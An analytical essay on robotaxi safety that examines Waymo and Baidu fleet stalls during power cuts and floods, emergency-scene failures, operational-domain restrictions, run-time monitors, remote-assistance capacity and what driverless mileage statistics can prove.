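On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars froze and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The software already had a rule for dark signals, which was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. But cars occasionally requested confirmation from remote staff before proceeding, and a car that waits in the middle of a junction blocks other traffic.

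When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, stopping reduced the risk of a collision but created a new risk for passengers. Some were afraid to get out because they would have had to cross live lanes on foot.

In a flood, the place where a car pulls over may already be unsafe or may become so. Knudsen's car first got stuck in Atlanta when it tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church parking lot. On 18 November 2026, when a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, a Waymo on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. Stopping was better than driving into the water, but *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car was blocking one of the few passable lanes, and that a bystander complained it was the shallowest. Another rider said that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it kept meeting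 flooded streets, and that he could no longer reach support.

The harm a stop causes depends a lot on how long it lasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ambulance or fire engine needs a particular block twice a day, at random times, and that a stopped robotaxi leaves no room to pass. The chance of holding one up is about 0.7 percent for a five-minute stop and about 12 percent for a 90-minute stop. The car's behaviour up to the moment it stops could be identical in both cases, so a test that ends there would score them the same.

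The better assumption is that stopping replaces one set of hazards with another. A test of a stop should continue until the passengers are safe and the road is clear, and it should record how long that takes. On Knudsen's trip, a notification first estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes, but after she spoke to a representative, a car with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes.

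Stopping is still a reasonable default when a car can't determine how deep the water is. If the San Antonio car had stopped, it would have blocked its lane, but it wouldn't have floated down a creek.

### Cars fail one at a time

Planning support for a fleet is easy if cars get stuck independently of one another. A developer can measure how often one car gets stuck, multiply by the number of cars, and hire enough remote staff and tow trucks to cover that number, plus a margin.

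Take an invented fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each of which is stuck for 0.1 percent of the time, or about a minute and a half a day. On average, one car is stuck at any given moment. If the cars are independent, the number stuck at once follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of finding *k* or more is

P(*K* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(1000, *j*) × 0.001^*j* × 0.999^(1000 − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 1000,

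where C(1000, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cars out of 1,000. The chance of finding ten or more stuck at a given moment is about one in nine million. For 100 or more, it is less than one in 10^150, so small that nobody would ever see it.

More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, so something they had in common must have stopped them. The fleet size and the rate in the calculation are invented, but no plausible values would make this event consistent with the assumption that cars fail independently.

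A common cause can also have almost no effect on the averages. Suppose that once every three years, an event stops 100 cars in the same imaginary fleet for 90 minutes. This raises the average number of cars stuck at any moment from one to less than 1.006. A developer could measure that average very accurately over a year without such an event and learn nothing about how many cars might be stuck on the worst day.

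The San Francisco power cut shows how a shared cause can disrupt traffic even when most of the cars behave well. Waymo said that its vehicles "successfully" handled 7,000 dark signals during the outage. That count doesn't conflict with the traffic jams, because a success rate of 99 percent would still mean about 70 failures in one city on one day.

The cars depended on one another because their requests for human confirmation all went to the same remote staff. On a normal day, an occasional request delays a car by a few seconds. If the staff can answer 300 requests an hour, they can keep up when 50 arrive. But if a citywide power outage raises that to 600, the backlog grows by 300 every hour, and a request made after one hour waits another hour for its answer. Each car is still following a cautious rule, but doing so now leaves it stopped in a junction. The news aggregator Particle.news,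 in *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Robotaxis During Flash Flood Warning, Resumes Service*, likewise reports that the scale of the signal failures overwhelmed remote assistance. Waymo responded by updating the software across its fleet to handle power outages better.

Eleven months later, the rider who couldn't reach support during the San Francisco flood guessed that too many people were calling at once. He may be wrong, and rider support does a different job from remote assistance, but when a storm stops many cars, many passengers have a reason to call.

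Construction zones show the same clustering on a smaller scale. Waymo's recall filing lists 13 cars entering closed freeway areas between 11 April and 18 May, and 12 of those entries fell on two days. If each had fallen on a random day in that period, the chance of 12 landing on two days would be less than one in a hundred billion. The list isn't complete, since Waymo says it also considered "other events", and companies tend to notice clusters more than isolated events. Still, the most likely explanation is that cars with the same software and similar routes met the same closures on the same nights and made the same mistakes.

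Developers can plan for failures that stop many cars at once by listing what all their cars share, such as the power supply, the mobile network, the weather, the latest map and software release, and the people who answer requests. They can then disrupt each one in a simulation of the whole fleet and count how many cars stop, where, and for how long. Single-car tests can miss these failures. In San Francisco, a test of one car at a junction with failed traffic lights would have passed thousands of times.

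### Unusual scenes are edge cases

Developers have to decide which scenarios to test first, and calling one an "edge case" is a way to give it low priority. Cruise's chief executive reportedly used the phrase for the 2023 incident in which a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian. The label can be reasonable when a scenario is rare and mild, or when so little is known about it that any test would be arbitrary.

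The US regulator has publicly objected to how driverless cars handle emergency scenes. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called the inability to handle such situations "a functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

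Morrison used a term from ISO 21448, and so rejected in advance the possible defence that a car has no safety defect if it worked as designed. In the standard's terms, emergency scenes are known hazardous scenarios, which developers are supposed to act on.

The letter names no company, but TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point towards Waymo. It cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo during an emergency. In one, the officer was on the way to a mass shooting. In June, an officer moved a Waymo that was blocking the road to a natural gas explosion at an apartment building.

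Emergency scenes can seem rare to one driver but be common across a fleet. If a car meets one every 20,000 miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 20 months and might think of it as unusual. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would meet seven or eight every day. The frequency per mile is the same, but the developer makes one decision about testing for all of the fleet's miles.

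Engineers can test the things on Morrison's list in many combinations without predicting a particular disaster, because those things are ordinary. A flare or a row of cones looks much the same at a gas explosion as at a burst pipe. Developers reasonably point out that hardly any two emergencies are alike and that nobody can stage every gas explosion, but these tests should cover many scenes nobody has thought of. A car may still misread a combination of things it can handle separately.

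The right response to an emergency scene depends on where the car is. A car about to enter the scene should stop or turn back, while a car already blocking an ambulance should move. A rule that strengthens one of these responses can weaken the other. A car can also react correctly at first and then start moving again too soon. The December 2025 school-bus recall involved Waymos that had stopped for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

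Morrison asked developers to focus on the problem immediately and said that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He specified no penalties and set no deadline for fixing the cars, although TNW's headline gives the end of July. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, called the letter a "call to action". It does mention the agency's enforcement powers, though, and after such a letter a developer would find it hard to argue that it hadn't known about the problem.

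TNW does not quote a reply from any developer. Six days earlier, Waymo had told NHTSA that its new freeway software responded better to emergency vehicles, but the improvement applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. In November, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV cited this incident as one reason for the freeway ban. Before lifting the ban, the agency wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to emergency vehicles and construction zones.

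A developer that includes emergency scenes in the operating domain from the start has to specify what the car should do in them and show that it does so. City dispatch records could help estimate how often a fleet will encounter such scenes. Unlike most data on rare events, these records exist before the first robotaxi arrives.

### What a narrower domain can do

ODDs are still useful despite these five failures, because they can reduce exposure even to hazards the developer doesn't understand. A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone, and a car parked on high ground during a flood avoids the hazards of driving through it, including the unknown ones.

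Restrictions are also much faster than software. The dates from Waymo's two recalls of 2026 show by how much.

| | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Incident that led to the restriction | 20 April | 18 May |
| New restriction | 20 April | 19 May |
| New software | In place when San Antonio service returned in September | 16 to 29 June |
| Later incident | 20 May, Atlanta | November, near Burlingame |

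In both cases, Waymo reduced the danger within about a day, without waiting to find out exactly what had gone wrong. It could act this quickly because it owns all the cars and can withdraw them itself, though single ownership also lets one mistake spread through the whole fleet. A carmaker recalling privately owned cars can't do anything comparable, because it would have to persuade thousands of owners to stop driving.

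The Atlanta storm is the main evidence against relying on restrictions alone. Let *c* be the share of dangerous encounters that a restriction prevents, and *r* the share of the remaining ones that the car handles correctly. The share that still ends badly is

(1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*).

If forecasts prevent 90 percent of encounters with deep water and the car handles none of the rest, 10 percent of the original danger remains. If the car also handles 90 percent of the rest, 1 percent remains. This calculation assumes that all encounters are equally hard, which is probably optimistic. The floods that forecasts miss are the sudden ones, and a car may have less time to react to them than to predicted floods.

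A restriction also takes time to carry out. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm of 18 November for hours and had cut back its operations before stopping them. The car on Oak Street was stuck at about 10:20 a.m., and a notice of the pause appeared in the app shortly after 11. Cars already on the road, some with passengers, have to return to base or find somewhere to wait in the conditions that the new limits exclude. The following week Waymo acted earlier, pausing its Bay Area service from Monday 23 November, ahead of the storms forecast for Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

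Restricting the ODD can also move risk elsewhere. When Waymo left the freeways in November, it kept serving passengers on surface streets, where cars drive more slowly but meet more pedestrians and junctions. Some passengers will have switched to human drivers, who also crash. Removing a hazardous condition from the ODD makes people safer overall only if the alternatives are less dangerous than the trips they replace.

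Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told TTNews in May that a pause was "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term, but that in the long term a robotaxi service has to function in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He thought Waymo would need more data on such conditions, which "probably means a lot of driving, or supervised manual driving".

Restricting a domain has a drawback, because a fleet that stays parked in every storm collects no evidence about driving in storms. A developer can collect that evidence by sending out cars with trained drivers while the driverless cars stay parked. This may be difficult on California's freeways. KQED reports that the DMV's order covers testing as well as operation, while the agency's statement refers to "driverless freeway operations". If the order also applies to cars with a safety driver, Waymo will have to use test tracks,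 simulation and freeways in other states to produce the evidence the DMV wants.

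## Can a robot tell that it has left the conditions it was validated for?

Waymo's staff can take a fleet off the road when they see a storm coming, but a car already out when a street floods has to detect the change itself. This requires run-time monitoring, which is software that checks during operation whether conditions are still the ones the developer designed for. Monitoring works fairly well for things a sensor can measure directly, such as rain or location. It is worse at detecting a neural network's errors in interpreting camera images, and it can miss a danger when the scene looks ordinary.

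### From a measurement to a response

While the robot is working, a monitor repeatedly measures the conditions, compares them with the ODD, estimates how much to trust the robot's perception, and selects a response.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) classifies rain of 0.77 centimetres an hour or more as heavy. Suppose a robotaxi's ODD excludes heavy rain by that definition, and its sensor reads 0.70, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The reading is inside the limit, but there is a 24 percent chance that the true rate is outside it. A rule that only compares the reading with the limit ignores this chance, so a careful design would act before the reading reaches 0.77.

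The last step is to respond, which can mean continuing, slowing down, stopping or asking remote staff for help. Slowing down suits rain that gradually worsens, because it gives the car more time to see and brake. The response can fail even when the earlier steps work, as it did in San Antonio, where the Waymo detected the flood and drove on at reduced speed.

### Written limits and learned ones

The rain rule is an ODD check, which compares measurements with specified limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that such monitors can be certified because engineers can verify that the software applies the limits correctly.

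Developers train networks on examples of pedestrians because nobody can write down limits for what a pedestrian looks like. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs unlike the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to distinguish inputs outside the ODD from inputs inside it that the network has not learned. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may include too few examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of the settings engineers chose for training. A location check can keep the car out of China, but it does not help with signs inside the ODD that the network failed to learn.

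The inputs can also change while their meaning stays the same, as when a network trained on daytime images is used at night. Hodge and colleagues call this covariate shift. The distribution of images, *p*(*x*), changes, but the probability of each label for a given image, *p*(*y*|*x*), does not.

An experiment by Dario and colleagues shows that an ODD monitor can leave much of the ODD unchecked. They trained a network to find the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft within set limits of position and angle. Only 64 percent of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the LARD dataset met the limits on position and angle, so the researchers discarded the rest. The images came with no weather data, so the monitor checked only position and angle and would accept a foggy image if the aircraft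 was within those limits.

### What the detectors measure

Some detectors check only the *input*. Dario and colleagues computed four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a statistical curve to each property's values in the training images and set the threshold at a quantile, for example the most extreme 1 percent. At run time, an image raises an alarm if any property falls outside its normal range.

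That threshold would still cause frequent false alarms. If 1 percent of ordinary images fall outside the range for each of the four properties, between 1 and 4 percent fall outside at least one range, depending on how much the four sets of images overlap. At one image a second, that means 36 to 144 false alarms an hour.

Other detectors use *features*, the numbers inside the network as it processes an image. Dario and colleagues recorded these numbers for detections that were correct in training, sorted them into groups, and drew a box around each group. A new detection raises an alarm if its features fall outside every box. The edges of the boxes are the threshold, so larger boxes produce fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

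The simplest family uses the network's own *confidence*. A classifier gives each possible label a raw score *z*, and the softmax formula turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the raw scores are 4 for "bag", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist", the largest softmax value is 0.94. Engineers use training data to choose a threshold, say 0.9, and the monitor rejects any prediction below it. This prediction would pass even if the object were a crouching child. Neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, so the monitor can miss the errors it is meant to catch.

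Dario and colleagues compared monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training set, plus 15 degraded versions of each with blur, noise, fog or altered brightness. They measured how many of the network's errors a monitor caught, how many it let through, and how many correct results it rejected. These are the right quantities to measure for a robotaxi too, but the test is much easier than monitoring a car on a street. The network had to find only one kind of object, and the researchers judged each image separately, whereas a car must handle continuous video of a crowded scene.

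### Linking uncertainty to conditions

Causal risk models include information that an image detector lacks, such as the fact that rain makes pedestrians harder to see. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built one for a self-parking car, starting from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They traced the hazard back through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to produce it, and tied each event to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed.

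They then converted the tree into a Bayesian network, in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Experts provide the initial probabilities, which simulation data can refine. The model also includes how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, and how much the neural network's outputs vary when the software repeatedly switches off random parts of it (Monte Carlo dropout). While the car drives, the Bayesian network uses current measurements to calculate a confidence score.

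As an invented example, suppose the table gives a 99 percent chance of correct detection in light rain and 90 percent in heavy rain. If the sensor data indicate a 60 percent chance that the rain is heavy and a 40 percent chance that it is light, the score is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.99, or 93.6 percent. The car can use this score to slow down before its perception makes a mistake.

This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of check, but there is little evidence for it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated it only in CARLA, a driving simulator, and reported no error rates. They also used simulation runs to refine the ODD's boundaries automatically, and some of the resulting rules look odd. For one range of sun angles, the car is inside the ODD with dimmer headlights but outside it with brighter ones. That may be a quirk of the simulated runs, and an engineer should catch it before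 it reaches a car. A causal model also includes only the conditions people thought to put in the tree, so it can't help much with hazards nobody foresaw.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A good OOD detector should raise an alarm when a robotaxi passes a man standing still on the pavement in an inflatable dinosaur costume, because few training sets contain one, even though the car only has to keep driving past him. But every monitor described so far could accept a scene in which the same car has stopped on an ordinary street in dry weather with a person underneath it. The car is still within its ODD, and its cameras show a road like thousands of others in the training data. Detecting contact with a person requires dedicated sensors and tests.

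Drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, Dario and colleagues note that a network may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones, so OOD detection is at best a rough guide to its errors. They prefer to judge feature and confidence detectors by whether they catch the network's mistakes rather than unfamiliar inputs. That seems right for safety, but it requires test images with known correct answers, and very few exist for rare events.

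### The price of a false alarm

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny in a laboratory can produce many false alarms across a fleet. Suppose a monitor makes one check per second for eight hours a day, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. Each vehicle would make 28,800 checks and average 0.29 false alarms a day. A fleet of 3,791, the number of driving systems in Waymo's flood recall, would average about 1,090 a day.

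The next table varies the rate and assumes that each alarm takes a remote assistant 30 seconds.

| False-alarm rate per check | Alarms per vehicle in 8 hours | Alarms per day in the fleet | Staff busy on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 28.8 | 109,000 | 114 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 | 10,900 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.29 | 1,090 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 109 | 0.1 |

If the 1,090 alarms arrived evenly, about one person could handle them. If each alarm took five minutes, the work would require 11 people. The image-property monitor above, with false alarms on at least 1 percent of images, would exceed the highest entry in the table.

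Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. This helps less than it would if the checks were independent, because whatever triggers one false alarm is usually still in view a second later. With independent checks, a 1 percent false alarm rate would fall to one in a million for three consecutive alarms.

They can also set a stricter threshold, but the monitor then misses some real dangers. Suppose the fleet meets three real dangers a day, and the monitor catches all of them along with its 1,090 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 360 is real, and staff who see that many false ones may start approving requests without looking closely. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 109 a day, so that about one alarm in 55 is real, but miss one of the three dangers.

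In principle, the threshold follows from the costs. If an unnecessary stop costs *F* and a missed danger costs *M*, the car should stop when the probability of danger exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is 10,000 times worse than an unnecessary stop, the car should stop when the probability of danger is about 1 in 10,000. This threshold is hard to apply because an OOD score measures how unusual an input is, not the probability of danger. *F*, the harm from an unnecessary stop, also varies. A stop on a quiet street delays a passenger by a minute, while one in front of an ambulance can do far more harm. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County of San Francisco, 2023) reports that Cruise's unexpected stops lasted from minutes to hours. *F* also rises when many cars stop together, as they did in the San Francisco flood of November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses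 service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

### Will remote staff catch what the monitor misses?

People at a remote centre can only partly make up for a poor monitor. They can correct some of its false alarms, but they are unlikely to catch dangers it misses, because they usually don't look at a car until it requests help.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US developers about remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists respond to requests from a truck. Waymo said more explicitly that its agents do not passively monitor vehicles to spot when to intervene. Tesla's operators likewise don't connect to cars at will. Nobody is therefore likely to be watching remotely if a monitor wrongly accepts a scene and the vehicle doesn't ask for help.

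Even when a car requests remote advice, the reply may come too late. Waymo told Markey that advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The signal itself is quick, with a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to US centres and 250 to those abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A delay of seconds is acceptable for a car waiting behind a parked lorry, but the Cruise robotaxi moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and a signal's round trip to a US centre takes about six times as long. Waymo also said that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not staff confirm it.

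Remote staff make mistakes too. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies, however, told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

Remote help also depends on how many agents are available. In February, Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. This can be enough on a normal day, partly because the cars resolve most of their requests themselves before an agent answers. Outsiders can't check how much spare capacity this leaves, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene.

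The best public test is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in requests during the outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026) gives more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which may be the same figure with each stoppage counted as a separate car. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

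If 70 agents had each cleared one stoppage every 30 seconds, they would have finished all 1,600 in about 11 minutes. The disruption lasted overnight, so the average response time from normal days was a poor guide to that night. Perhaps requests took much longer than usual, cars sent new requests at each dark junction, or only some of the agents were available for San Francisco. Waymo hasn't published the data that would show why.

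The telephone line for emergency crews was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that, from July 2026, a state law would require such lines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

More staff would help, but the order in which they free the cars matters too. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who treat each car separately may advise one that is still blocked. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Both may have contributed, since the software sent so many requests at once.

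Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but it gave no figures. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are overloaded. This comes too late for cars already stopped at a dark junction. Aurora's safety requirements go further. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck must reach safety on its own, for example by pulling off the freeway. Engineers can test this by leaving its requests unanswered.

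## Can driving experience show that a severe event is rare enough?

A developer whose monitors and remote staff might both miss a dangerous event can still argue that the event is too rare to justify stopping the fleet. Cruise's leaders made a similar argument the day after the 2023 dragging. A driving record can support such a claim only if it covers a great many miles driven with similar software on similar streets.

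### What an event-free record rules out

Suppose a severe event happens at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and each occurrence is independent of the others. The number of events in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is

*P*(0) = exp(−λ*n*).

By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting exp(−λ*n*) to 0.05 gives λ*n* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. With no events in *n* miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is therefore about

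3/*n*.

A fleet must drive 30 million miles without a severe event to rule out rates above one per 10 million miles, and 300 million miles to rule out rates above one per 100 million.

Those two rates are the low and high ends of Cruise's estimate of how often a collision like the one in San Francisco could recur. Even if its cars had driven their roughly five million miles without such a collision, that would have ruled out only rates above one per 1.7 million miles, six times the high end of the estimate.

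Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2016. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) summarises their result: automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The smaller figure follows from the 3/*n* rule. If human drivers cause one death per 108 million miles, as Abdel-Aty and Ding report for California, a fleet needs about 324 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. The larger figures apply when the rate must be measured precisely. Measuring it to within 10 percent takes about 384 events, or 41 billion miles at the human death rate, and halving the margin of error quadruples the distance.

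In 2016 even the smaller figure looked out of reach, since 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover only about 22 million miles a year. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026. Yet if an event had never happened in those 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on its rate would still be one per 90 million miles.

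### How the largest fleet compares with human drivers

Mild collisions happen much more often than severe ones, so it takes fewer miles to detect a difference in the rate of mild collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) relied on this when Waymo had only 6.1 million miles, driven with trained operators on board. Waymo now has enough driverless miles to compare serious-injury rates too. Its latest figures cover surface streets in five areas.

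| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports a reduction of 55 crashes, or 95 percent, which implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. An exact 95 percent Poisson interval for three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

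Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and raises the any-injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because two human drivers who hit each other produce one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a robotaxi fleet usually contributes one vehicle to each of its crashes. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70 percent.

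In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the reports of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They counted 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, which is 68 percent below the rate for human drivers (95 percent interval 60 to 75 percent). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the reduction is 81 percent (68 to 89 percent).

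The two comparisons differ most over San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury rate is 90 percent below the human rate in its own comparison and about 76 percent below it in the IIHS comparison. For all police-reportable crashes, the IIHS reduction in San Francisco is only 35 percent.

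Some of Waymo's advantage in injuries comes from empty cars, since nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they also cover property damage. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

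The title of an article by Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, seems too strong for injuries on Waymo's streets, but it is still right about deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would be expected to have 1.1 such crashes in Waymo's 50 million. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the human rate would have a one in three chance of having none. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes on average, with a 15 percent chance of three or fewer. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

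### A good total can hide one bad mechanism

Suppose an update to a fleet with Waymo's serious-injury rate introduces a flaw that seriously injures someone once every 100 million miles, the low end of Cruise's estimate. The fleet's rate almost doubles, from 0.011 to 0.021 per million miles, but is still 90 percent below the human benchmark. A regulator who looked only at the total would see an excellent record, even though a single flaw that engineers might be able to remove would cause nearly half of the serious injuries.

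Waymo's crash counts also obscure some of the events that matter here. Waymo records the worst injury in each crash sequence. If a car hit a pedestrian, seriously injured her and then dragged her, the total would rise by one, the same as if the car had stopped after hitting her. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle. Police data on human drivers work the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the count leaves out a passenger stuck in a stalled car or an ambulance patient delayed by one.

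Waymo uses a safety case, rather than these totals, to decide whether its system is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo uses the crash comparison afterwards as a check.

### When miles don't add up

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but a new software release can change that risk. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million event-free miles on older releases and 20 million on the current one. Pooling all the miles gives an upper limit of one event per 90 million miles, while the current release's miles alone give a much higher limit of one event per 6.7 million miles.

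Waymo pools the miles driven by different software releases, and it points out that researchers pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic braking. Splitting the miles by release would also leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. Pooling makes sense for measuring how the fleet has affected road safety so far, but it can't show that the latest update introduced no new faults. To use old miles as evidence about new software, a developer has to argue separately that the update made nothing worse.

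Moving to new places causes a similar problem. In the IIHS data, Waymo had two crashes in its first 0.6 million driverless miles in Austin, a rate 3 percent above the human one. An exact interval for two events runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to tell whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than the human one. After 21 million miles there, Waymo's injury rate was 84 percent below its benchmark. The company has no comparable figures for freeways, where its cars drove into construction zones in 2026, or for snow, which is rare in all five areas.

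One company's miles are even weaker evidence about another company's cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found 14.1 crashes per million miles in Waymo's early driverless service in San Francisco and 63.9 in Cruise's early deployed service there. IIHS president David Harkey, quoted in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), described driverless cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

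Events may also come in clusters, as they did when groups of Waymos entered the same closed freeways on the same nights. If each cluster contains six events on average, a clean record puts an upper bound of 3/*n* on the rate of clusters and 18/*n* on the rate of events. The fleet then needs six times as many miles to support the same claim.

### Many kinds of event, each seldom seen

Two hypothetical fleets each have one severe event per million miles. The first has ten kinds of event that each occur once per 10 million miles, and the second has 1,000 kinds that each occur once per billion miles. Both fleets drive 100 million miles, and their engineers perfectly fix every kind of event they see.

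Both fleets should have about 100 severe events. The first will almost certainly have encountered all ten kinds, so its severe events stop. The second will have encountered about 95 kinds, which leaves 905 in place and reduces its rate of severe events by less than 10 percent. A distribution like the second has a heavy tail, meaning that much of the risk comes from kinds of event that are each very rare. The rare hazards that Koopman and Widen suspect exist would produce a heavy tail.

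A developer can get some idea of which situation it is in from its own records. The Good–Turing estimate puts the combined rate of all unseen kinds at roughly

*f*₁/*n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The second fleet would expect about 90 of these in its 100 million miles, which correctly suggests that 0.9 severe events per million miles are still to come from kinds nobody has seen. For the first fleet, the estimate would be close to zero.

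The estimate depends on how analysts sort events into kinds. Filing the Cruise collision under "pedestrian collisions" adds it to a familiar group and leaves *f*₁ unchanged, while filing it under "moved with a person underneath" raises *f*₁ by one. Sorting by the flaw that engineers would have to fix seems most useful, because it shows whether past repairs are likely to prevent the next event.

### Adding what engineers already know

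The 3/*n* rule doesn't include any evidence a developer gathered before its cars started driving. Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers use one limited claim from that evidence while making worst-case assumptions about everything else.

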